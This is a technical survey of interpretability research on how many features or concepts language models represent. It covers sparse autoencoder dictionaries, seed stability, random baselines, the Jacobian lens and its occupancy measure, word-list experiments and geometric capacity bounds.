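If larger dictionaries only split the latents of smaller ones, a researcher could merge the pieces and recover a stable count. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries do only this, using a method they call stitching. They trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They then inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If a latent lowers the error, they call it novel, because it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the enlarged dictionary is rebuilding the same part of the activation twice, so the new latent should replace its counterparts instead of joining them.

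Latents were sorted by cosine similarity because there were too many combinations to test. A latent from a larger GPT-2 dictionary counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One latent in the larger dictionary is active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller one have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, and the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher.

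Leask and colleagues doubled the dictionary size four times, from 768 latents to 12,288. Each doubling produced novel latents, and adding them to the smaller dictionary lowered its error on average. A smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete as well as coarse. Some of the other latents each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

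The number of novel latents depends on the cut-off, which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data. They used 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B and 0.7 for the other model, so comparing the two models' counts of novel latents would mean little.

To find out whether latents have smaller parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in the dictionary of a large GPT-2 autoencoder. This "meta-autoencoder" rebuilds each direction as a sparse sum of about four "meta-latents" from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

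Leask and colleagues checked these breakdowns by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary with 3,072 entries, which suggests that many entries in a large dictionary are combinations of entries that a small dictionary already has.

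The feature count for this layer is 49,152 if we count latents and 2,304 if we count the meta-latents used to break them down, and the researchers chose both numbers. The meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so a latent may contain something that no meta-latent captures. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They leave open whether such units exist, and they note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

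### Changing only the random seed

Researchers choose the dictionary size deliberately, but nobody would want a count of features to depend on the random seed. If the size is set at 32,768 entries, changing the seed doesn't change the total, but it may change which entries the dictionary contains.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders of that size on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, with the highest possible average similarity. They did this separately for the decoder's directions, which rebuild the activation, and the encoder's, which determine when a latent is active. They counted a latent as shared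 if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

With nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary had no partner in any of the other eight dictionaries. Pooling all nine would therefore give more than 100,000 latents that occur in only one dictionary (9 × 0.35 × 32,768), over three times the size of any single dictionary. The share without a partner falls slowly with each added seed, but the best-fitting curve levels off above zero, which suggests that further seeds would keep producing new latents.

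Many of these unshared latents are interpretable. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it under the other seed has a similarity of 0.10 and is active on characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary could easily have missed the court citation feature.

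Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap also depends on other settings. It falls when the dictionary is larger or more latents are active at once, and rises with longer training. Autoencoders that use a sparsity penalty shared more latents than top-k ones. Earlier studies of small sparsity-penalty dictionaries on GPT-2 had reported an overlap above 90%.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k dictionaries of 16,384 entries on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed, to see which latents recur. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent. The average share was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Many recurred in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

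An average of 0.75 means two of these dictionaries should share about 75% of their latents, well above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. The gap has several possible causes, because the studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and only Paulo and Belrose required the encoders to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, so in one test the researchers deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents but only 11% of those for stable latents, whose descriptions more often refer to phrases and broader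 groups of meanings.

The unstable latents still have structure as a group. They occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and largely the same dimensions under every seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents in one dictionary from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on dictionaries from other seeds.

Individual directions can vary between seeds while the space they span stays the same, as an example in three dimensions shows. Suppose one seed gives the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another gives (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions of length one, and both span the whole space. The highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.7, no latents match, so pooling the two dictionaries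 gives six distinct latents. If the cut-off is lowered to 0.65, each latent can be paired with one from the other dictionary, and the count falls to three.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similar prediction from theory. Only reordering or rescaling the latents leaves an autoencoder's function exactly the same, but a group of latents that are active together may also have some freedom to mix. Different seeds should therefore agree more reliably on the subspace that such a group spans than on the directions within it. A researcher could report the subspace's dimension, which is three for both seeds in the example, but like rank, it cannot be used to count features in superposition.

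### Counting only the latents that have a meaning

A more cautious researcher would count only the latents that stand for something. The usual kind of test, which Heap and colleagues used, checks whether a written description of a latent predicts its activity on other texts.

The result depends on which other texts the researcher uses. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random sample of test texts would probably contain neither, so the researcher could not use it to check whether the description was right.

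A latent can also get a high interpretability score while covering only part of a concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts on which a latent was active, had it write ten similar texts, and checked how many of those activated the latent. They drew the latents from a dictionary with about a million entries, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts. Poorly matched texts do not seem to explain the failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the original examples, and they gave genuine examples the same rating 83% of the time.

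Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of autoencoder. One known cause is absorption, where a latent for mathematics stays inactive on algebra because a narrower latent for algebra is active instead. If each latent covers less of its concept in a larger dictionary, more latents can pass a test of meaning even if the model has no more concepts. The evidence covers only some latents. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of their sample from the million-entry dictionary because those latents were too rarely active or were inactive on shortened versions of their own examples.

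A census by Wang and colleagues shows how much a count of meaningful latents can depend on the autoencoder. They compared the usual approach, which trains the autoencoder on the activation at each token, with one they call Mean-Chunk, which trains it on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Both dictionaries had 65,536 entries and were trained on activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba.

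They drew 1,000 entries at random from each dictionary. A second language model judged each entry by reading ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document. The judge was not told which method had produced the entry. An entry passed if at least six passages shared a stable concept or function and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, could fully explain the activity. In the Mean-Chunk sample 348 entries passed, compared with 172 in the token-level sample.

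If the same shares hold for the whole dictionaries, this layer has about 22,800 semantic latents by one method and 11,300 by the other. The typical sampling error for each figure is below 1,000, too small to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues used the same model, layer, dictionary size, sparsity budget, training text, judge and pass criteria for both methods, and changed only whether the autoencoder described passages or single tokens.

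However, the criteria may suit one method better than the other. They treat exact words, named entities and programming syntax as surface patterns, so a latent for Albert Einstein could fail even though many researchers would call it a concept. An autoencoder that describes single tokens is likely to have many such latents. The share also varied among passage-based methods. When Wang and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the neighbouring passage, the share ranged from 29.5% to 34.4% across three settings of that task's importance.

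Even the lower total, 11,300, could exceed the number of concepts in the layer, because the census tested each entry separately and would count two entries that stand for the same concept twice.

All these counts give every latent the same weight, although some are much more active than others. Zhang and Wang found that in dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 entries, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. The latents that contributed most were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A dictionary may therefore describe much of a typical activation badly even if most of its latents pass a test of meaning.

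Wang and colleagues also calculated an "effective number" of latents, a measure ecologists use for species. Ten latents that contribute equally have an effective number of ten, but if one of them contributes nearly everything, the effective number is close to one. In an autoencoder trained only to predict neighbouring passages, the effective number was 32.5% of the live latents in the sample, more than five times the figure for the token-level method, although both dictionaries had the same number of entries.

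### What random baselines can match

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and still obtained many latents with good explanations. Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead.

They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a weighted sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave every autoencoder 3,200 entries and the correct sparsity. One design, BatchTopK, keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, meaning that only 3 had a similarity above 0.8 to any entry in the dictionary. A top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in a real model,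 top-k recovered 43% and three other designs recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

Counting the entries in these dictionaries would have given the right number of features, 3,200, even where the dictionary contained almost none of the right features. The count was right because the researchers had set the dictionary size to that number, and a dictionary twice as long could have led someone to estimate 6,400.

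For their experiments on Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues built three restricted autoencoders. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary's directions are random and never change. In the frozen-encoder version, the directions used to detect latents are random and fixed, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, the dictionary's directions can change, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The table gives their results for BatchTopK.

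| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy in reading a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success in editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability and the fully trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder is the most awkward case for counts, because its detecting directions were random and yet about 30% of the latents sampled from it scored above 0.7. A researcher who counted features on this basis would report some 22,000 "interpretable features" in the whole dictionary, though a score of 0.7 is modest on a test where guessing gives 0.5, and a random direction can still pick up structure in a trained model's activations.

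Full training does improve results. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons across two designs and three layers of two language models. The fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30, and were significantly better for reading concepts in 21 and for editing facts in 20. No single restricted version in the table matches full training on every measure. Heap and colleagues also found that trained language models kept some advantages over random ones.

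The soft-frozen version also has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a concept's direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given concept, but partial alignment could explain much of its success. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to such a concept. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the reading score from 0.66 to 0.64, so partial alignment is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They present their results as a criticism of the standard tests, not a rejection of autoencoders as such.

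### Stable latents, useful dictionaries and levelling off

One could still argue that the stable latents are real features and count only those. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues offer some support, because stable latents account for most of the reconstruction. The researchers also pooled the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary dictionaries.

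A latent that recurs across seeds is unlikely to be an accident of one seed, but it may still result from a bias that all the runs share, such as the sparsity term's bias towards directions that combine concepts, like "French recipe". The number of stable latents also depends on the cut-offs of 0.7 for similarity and 95% for recurrence. Recurrence across different training objectives would be better evidence, since those objectives might not produce the same combinations.

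Others defend dictionaries on practical grounds. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activations. Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that the choice of dictionary matters. In a search for another passage from the same document with little shared wording, the autoencoder trained to predict neighbouring passages put the right one in its top five 77% of the time, against 64% for the best token-level method. Mean-Chunk was better at detecting backtracking, where a text revises an earlier plan. It detected 66% of cases without cue words such as "wait", compared with under 5% for the token-level methods. That test was hard for token-level methods by design, because it removed the words on which their latents had been active.

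These are good reasons to use a dictionary, but they do not support a claim about how many features the model has, because the best dictionary for one task was not the best for another.

If the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, that would be stronger evidence that the count describes the model. The measured length of a circle approaches a limit as the ruler gets shorter, while that of Britain's coast keeps rising. Neither Leask and colleagues nor Paulo and Belrose report a feature count that levels off. In the stitching experiments, every doubling of the dictionary from 768 to 12,288 entries brought novel latents.

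Reconstruction error, which measures how well a dictionary rebuilds activations, flattens as dictionaries grow. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the first doubling cut the error by 18%, and the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 entries, by 6%. But all eight autoencoders trained on the same 300 million tokens, which may have been too few for the largest ones. The error can also stop falling while latents continue to split and combine as the dictionary grows.

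Paulo and Belrose conclude from the falling overlap between seeds that autoencoders seem to "diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". But the overlap could also fall if the number of real features were fixed. If a layer had exactly 10,000 features that every seed found, and all other latents varied from seed to seed, the shared latents would make up 61% of a dictionary with 16,384 entries, 31% with 32,768 and 15% with 65,536. When the dictionary doubles, the number of shared latents stays the same if their share halves, and rises if their share falls by less than half. Researchers who use overlap as evidence should therefore report the number of shared latents at each size as well as the percentage.

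The training text could also make the count level off. An autoencoder is unlikely to devote a latent to a concept that rarely occurs in its training text, however large the dictionary. The researcher would need to add more text, and other kinds of text, to find out whether the model or the text had set the limit.

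## Counting the concepts a model holds active at one moment

A dictionary's size concerns everything a model might represent over a large body of text, which is a separate matter from how many concepts are active while the model processes one token. A top-k autoencoder cannot measure the number active at one token, because the researcher chooses k in advance. Anthropic's researchers used a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They derived one direction for each token in the vocabulary from how the model's own layers respond to small changes, without training a dictionary. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these directions are active at a typical token.

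### The Jacobian lens

The researchers looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at one layer and one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the stream at the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. For small changes the effect is roughly proportional to the cause, and a matrix of partial derivatives, called the Jacobian, gives the proportions. The Jacobian lens is the average of this matrix over many contexts:

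J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream after layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the final layer at token t′. The average covers every t, every t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each.

Averaging can cancel effects whose direction depends on the context. If a small increase in one coordinate raises a final coordinate by three times as much in half the contexts and lowers it by three times as much in the other half, the average effect is zero. If the factors are instead 3 and 1, the average is 2, and the lens keeps the effect.

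To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last step, which normalises the stream and multiplies it by a matrix W_U to score every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. An activation close to the lens vector for "seven" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to say "seven".

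In one trial, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top lens readings were "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and "seven" in later ones, though the model was writing none of these words. The directions also affect behaviour. When the model had silently picked soccer as its sport, swapping the "Soccer" component of its activations for an equal amount of "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby".

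### From a ranking to a count

The lens scores every token, so it produces a ranking and not a count. To get a count, the researchers approximate the activation by a sum of a few lens vectors:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every coefficient c zero or positive.

There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so many such sums are possible. A search procedure called gradient pursuit selects one. It finds the lens vector that best matches the activation, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, adjusting the coefficients as it goes. On the French recipe activation (1, 1) from the earlier example, it would select the diagonal vector first and then stop, giving a count of one.

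The procedure needs a value for k. The researchers usually keep it at 25 or below, using 16 in one experiment and 10 in another. They justify this ceiling with a measurement they call occupancy, the point at which adding another lens vector improves the reconstruction less than adding another random direction would. To find that point, they run the search once with the lens vectors and once with an equally large set of random directions.

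Without this comparison, the search would have no natural stopping point, because some direction always slightly matches what is left of the activation. Among 100,000 random directions in a 5,000-dimensional space, the best match to an activation accounts for about 0.4% of its squared length by chance, and the 25th best still accounts for more than 0.2%.

In Sonnet 4.5, occupancy is near zero through the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau with a median of about 25 that lasts until shortly before the output. Occupancy also varies from one context to another. With k set to the median, the lens vectors never explain more than 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the random directions explain, so the count leaves out most of what the stream contains at that moment.

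The result also depends on which random directions serve as the control. Lens vectors form clusters, since words with related meanings have similar vectors, whereas independent random directions do not. A control used elsewhere in the paper keeps the clusters by rotating a copy of all the lens vectors together at random. A clustered set has fewer distinct directions and so fewer chances of a lucky match, so this control could give an occupancy above 25. Random directions drawn to favour the parts of the stream where activations vary most would match better and could give an occupancy below 25.

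The researchers tested many variants of the lens. They changed the final layer used in the derivative, held attention patterns fixed, replaced the mean with a median, and averaged over one to 1,000 text samples. The lens recovered known intermediate concepts about equally well under most of these choices, and ten samples were enough to beat two older lenses. These tests are good evidence that the lens finds concepts the model uses, but they don't measure how much the figure of 25 would change under the same variations.

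### What one lens vector stands for

This method counts tokens that each have a direction, and a concept may need several tokens or have none of its own. "Prompt injection" appears in the lens as "prompt" and "injection", so it counts as two. "Photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". Some abstract concepts may be spread so thinly over many tokens that none stands out.

One concept can also have several tokens. On a page of fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "false", "fraud" and the Chinese character for "fake". The decomposition removes some of this repetition, because once the search has subtracted one vector, a near-copy accounts for little of what remains. Wang and Reid measured the difference on three other models in a paper described below. When they took the eight highest-scoring tokens, 30–37% of readings included two that differed only in capitals or a plural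 ending, compared with 0.3% or less when they used the decomposition. The decomposition is less likely to remove related words than spelling variants. After Sonnet 4.5 had read the single word "shark", its lens readings included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean".

Anthropic's researchers built two extensions that use larger units. The template lens derives a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens, and gives "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens gives "black". The oracle lens describes an activation in short phrases, such as "personal leverage over him". Its examples list ten phrases per activation, but the researchers fixed that number beforehand, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the model holds active.

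Occupancy is also hard to compare between models because its units come from each model's vocabulary. If one model's tokenizer keeps "photosynthesis" whole and another's splits it into three tokens, the two counts have different units even when the models represent the same things.

### Three claims about the number 25

"About 25 concepts are active" could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

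| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 25 lens vectors are enough for this decomposition | The gain from each further vector, compared with a control |
| Only a few lens vectors are strongly active | The sizes of all the coefficients, and a stated threshold for "strongly" |
| The model can hold only a limited number of concepts | Experiments that add items until the number present stops rising |

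The occupancy measurement supports the claim about the decomposition if "enough" means "as many as beat the control". The measurement does not show that 25 vectors rebuild the activation.

The researchers have some separate evidence for the claim that few vectors are strongly active. They calculated the excess kurtosis of the lens scores, a measure of how much more often extreme values occur than in a bell curve. It is near zero in the first third of the layers and high in the middle ones, so a few tokens there score far above the rest. Kurtosis does not measure how many, however. A sharp bend in the curve of variance explained against k would mark a natural cut-off. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) looked for one by rebuilding the decomposition for three openly available models, and found none. In the most conventional of the three, 25 vectors explained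 91% of the variance that 50 did, but in the other two they explained 78% and 63%. Wang and Reid call the limit of 25 a convention, not a saturation point, for those two models.

Neither kind of evidence bears on the maximum number of concepts a model can hold active at once, just as finding 25 people in a hall on most evenings reveals little about how many it can seat. To find the maximum, researchers have to test the model on inputs that call for more concepts at once.

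### Loading more words

The Anthropic researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 comma-separated lists of 80 words and read the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens at any middle layer.

When the words in a list were unrelated, about six of those read so far appeared in the readings at any comma. That number stayed flat as the list went on, with each new word displacing an older one. When the words all came from a single category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not reached yet. When a list changed category every 20 words, the old category disappeared from the readings within a few words.

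| What the researchers counted in Sonnet 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors in the decomposition at one token and one layer | About 25 (median) |
| Words from an unrelated list, present at any middle layer | About 6 |
| Words from an unrelated list, present at one chosen layer | 1 or 2 |
| Words from an 80-word list on one theme, present at any middle layer | Nearly all 80 |

All four numbers describe what is active in the same model at one token. For the last row, the researchers think the model represents the category and the lens displays it as many of its members. On that view, the model holds one concept even though the count is in the dozens. The total also depends on the counting rule. At most 25 words can rank in the top 25 at any one layer, so a total near 80 is possible only because the rule pools layers.

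Related words still stayed and unrelated ones still dropped out when the researchers changed the cut-off of 25. The plateau for unrelated words is therefore the paper's best evidence for some kind of limit. The height of the plateau is less certain, because it falls from six to one or two when the researchers look at a single layer.

The limit also varies with the kind of content, which a single number of slots would not predict. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence while concentrating on two things at once. When both were ideas, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, and one was among the top ten readings at a token, the other was too 46% of the time. The rate was 53% in a control that compared separate prompts, so the two ideas shared tokens about as often as chance would predict. When one was an idea and the other a sum, they shared a token 9% of the time, against 29% in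 the control. The answer to the sum reached the top five readings somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the model had only the sum to do, and in 72% when it had both.

The model may still be able to use a word that has dropped out of the lens. A transformer can use attention to retrieve what it computed at any earlier token, so the list is still available if a later step needs it. The plateau of six limits only what is ready for use at one token. To test how much of the list the model could recall, a researcher would have to ask it for the words.

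Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In that theory, the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare the count of 25 with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. They suspect that the count "may be artificially elevated" by the use of output tokens, because several tokens may describe different sides of one object or scene. They would rather describe the contents as a single state of mind than as dozens of separate items. After seeing the list experiments, they added that there seem to be one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total.

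This brings the model's number close to the human one, but the two numbers come from different tasks with different rules for what counts as an item. Psychologists also have difficulty deciding what counts as an item, because people remember more letters when the letters form familiar words. The comparison would mean more if someone gave people and models the same lists and scored both by recall.

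### Reading the same content from different distances

Wang and Reid mainly studied looped transformers, a less common architecture that passes the stream through the same layers several times. Of the two they tested, Huginn-0125 has a core of four layers that runs 16 times, with two ordinary layers before it and two after, and Ouro-2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. For comparison, they also tested Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

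A lens has a target, the later point in the network whose response the derivative measures. The further away the target is, the more the effects differ between contexts, and the more they cancel when averaged. On Huginn, a lens is reliable only within about two passes of its target. The researchers therefore began with four lenses, whose targets came after passes 4, 8, 12 and 16, and read each layer through a lens whose target lay ahead of it.

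With those four lenses, the number of concepts counted in Huginn rose steadily with depth, as if the model were accumulating them. But the later layers were also closer to their targets, and that alone can raise the count. For example, if every pass contained 40 readable concepts and the lens lost half of them for each pass of distance from its target, distances of 3, 2, 1 and 0 passes would give counts of 5, 10, 20 and 40.

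Wang and Reid fitted twelve more lenses, so that every pass had a target at its end. The rise disappeared, and the count stayed between 31 and 44 across eleven consecutive passes in the middle of the network. It was 5 in the earliest part and 92 in the final layers. Within each pass, the count still rose as the target got closer, which is the same distance effect on a smaller scale.

The 31 to 44 "slots" are not comparable with Sonnet's 25, because a slot is one appearance of a tracked word at one layer and one token, and the researchers added up the slots over four layers and the whole of one short exchange about what elephants eat. A word that stays active for ten tokens at one layer counts as ten slots. The corrected figures do support a comparison between depths. On this prompt, the same concepts were about as readable in the twelfth pass as in the fifth.

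Distance could also affect the Sonnet result, because all of its layers share a target near the end of the network and the early layers are furthest from it. Distance is unlikely to explain the plateau through the middle layers, where it shrinks steadily while the count stays level. It could more easily explain the near-zero count in the first third, though Anthropic's researchers say they do not know whether that count reflects the model or the lens.

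One relevant test, which does not use the lens, gave the model blends of two country names and tracked whether its activations lay between those for the two pure names. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about the depth where occupancy begins, they jumped to one country or the other. This suggests that something in the model changes at that depth, but it does not show that no concepts were active earlier.

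### Two ways of reading the same states

Wang and Reid also counted concepts by selecting the eight most probable tokens at each layer and token position, a simpler rule used in a public demonstration of the lens. The two rules seldom chose the same tokens. The number of shared tokens divided by the number chosen by either rule averaged between 0.07 and 0.24. Most of the patterns across layers still appeared under both rules, and under all twelve combinations of k and threshold that Wang and Reid tried for the decomposition.

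Under the top-eight rule, concepts that Qwen never wrote down seemed to fade in the last layers of the network. They filled 1,076 slots in the middle layers, compared with 1,116 for words that Qwen did write, and 56 near the end, compared with 231. Under the decomposition, the corresponding figures were 42 and 326 in the middle layers and 37 and 112 near the end, so the unwritten concepts had a larger share near the end. The top-eight rule caused the fading because it has only eight places, and words the model is about to write displace the other concepts.

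The other pattern was in Ouro, where the top-eight rule found more slots inside the middle band of layers than outside it. In the decomposition this is true per layer but not always in total. In the last loop, the 17 layers in the band averaged 22.3 slots each and the 30 layers outside it averaged 16.6, which makes about 379 slots inside and 498 outside.

Even a count of zero may depend on a threshold. Using the decomposition, the researchers found no unwritten concepts in Qwen's first 20 layers, but only because they ignored coefficients below 5% of the activation's length. Without that threshold, the search fills all its available slots at every layer with vectors that contribute almost nothing.

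Wang and Reid also repeated the word-list experiment with lists of four blocks of 20 words. The table gives the average number of words present towards the end of a list.

| Model | Parameters | Words ranked near the top | Words in the decomposition | The same, with the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 billion | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
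| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

Changing the counting rule moves Qwen's measured capacity from 0.1 to 2.0 words. The largest model scores lowest on every rule, which would be odd if the scores measured memory. Scores are higher for models whose middle layers are easier to read with the lens, and Wang and Reid conclude that their figures describe what the lens can detect. They contrast these figures with the "~25 words" in the Anthropic study, but 25 is the number of lens vectors in a decomposition. The closest figure from Anthropic's word lists is about six, for unrelated words, so the gap between the studies is smaller than Wang and Reid suggest.

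The lens can probably detect some concepts that are present but idle, although they argue that it cannot because it is built entirely from effects on later output. It averages those effects over many texts, so it would still register an idle concept stored along a direction that usually affects output. "Orange" appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 was copying a sentence with no fruit in it. But if a model stores idle content in some other form and converts it only when needed, the lens would miss it, and we could not tell from a low count whether a concept was absent or idle.

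### How many directions fit in a space

Two other measures of size avoid the vocabulary altogether. One is the number of directions a space can hold if none of them may overlap much. In d dimensions only d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly so. Let ε be the largest cosine similarity allowed between any two, in either sense. Two random directions exceed ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−dε²/2). A set of N directions has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds it is less than N²e^(−dε²/2). This is no greater than one as long as

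N ≤ e^(dε²/4),

so a suitable set of that size must exist. For a stream with 4,000 dimensions, the formula guarantees the following:

| Largest similarity allowed, ε | Directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | About 22,000 |
| 0.15 | About 5.9 billion |
| 0.20 | About 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Doubling the tolerance ε from 0.10 to 0.20 multiplies the guaranteed count by about ten trillion. A statement such as "this layer has room for billions of concepts" therefore depends mostly on ε, and the choice of ε is arbitrary unless someone works out how much overlap the network's later layers can tolerate. The formula also doesn't depend on training, so it gives the same answer for a random network of the same width.

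This is a storage capacity, and the number of concepts that can be active together is much smaller. Suppose k concepts are active with strength 1, their directions in d dimensions are random, and a later layer detects a concept by measuring the activation along its direction. The reading for an inactive concept should be zero, but overlaps with the active directions make it typically about √(k/d). Among 100,000 inactive concepts, the highest reading will be about 4.4 times the typical one. To keep it below 0.5, k must be less than d × (0.5/4.4)², which is about 52 for 4,000 dimensions.

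The answer is of the same order as 25, but that is weak support for either number, because the answer would change with the width, the number of candidates or a reading method that accounts for the overlaps. The calculation is more useful for showing how the two capacities differ. A slightly looser tolerance multiplies the number of directions a space can store, while the number that can be active together grows only in proportion to d.

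### The participation ratio

The other measure estimates how many dimensions a set of activations really uses. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the activations along their principal directions, the perpendicular directions that successively capture the most variance. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If three directions have equal variances, PR is 3²/3 = 3. For the variances 9, 0.9 and 0.1 from the earlier example, it is 10²/81.82, or about 1.2. Those activations have rank three, and a variance threshold of 0.2 gave a count of two. PR needs no threshold, and rotating the stream or doubling every activation does not change it.

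The participation ratio (PR) is sensitive to a single dominant direction. A hundred directions with a variance of 1 each have a PR of 100. Adding one more with a variance of 100 reduces the PR to 200²/10,100, or about 4, although the original hundred are unchanged.

PR also describes a collection of activations, and it can differ greatly from the number of concepts active at one token. Suppose a model has 100 perpendicular concept directions and activates exactly one at a time, each equally often. PR is then 99, because subtracting the average removes one dimension. If the model instead activates all 100 together and only their common strength varies, PR is 1. Like rank, PR cannot count concepts in superposition.

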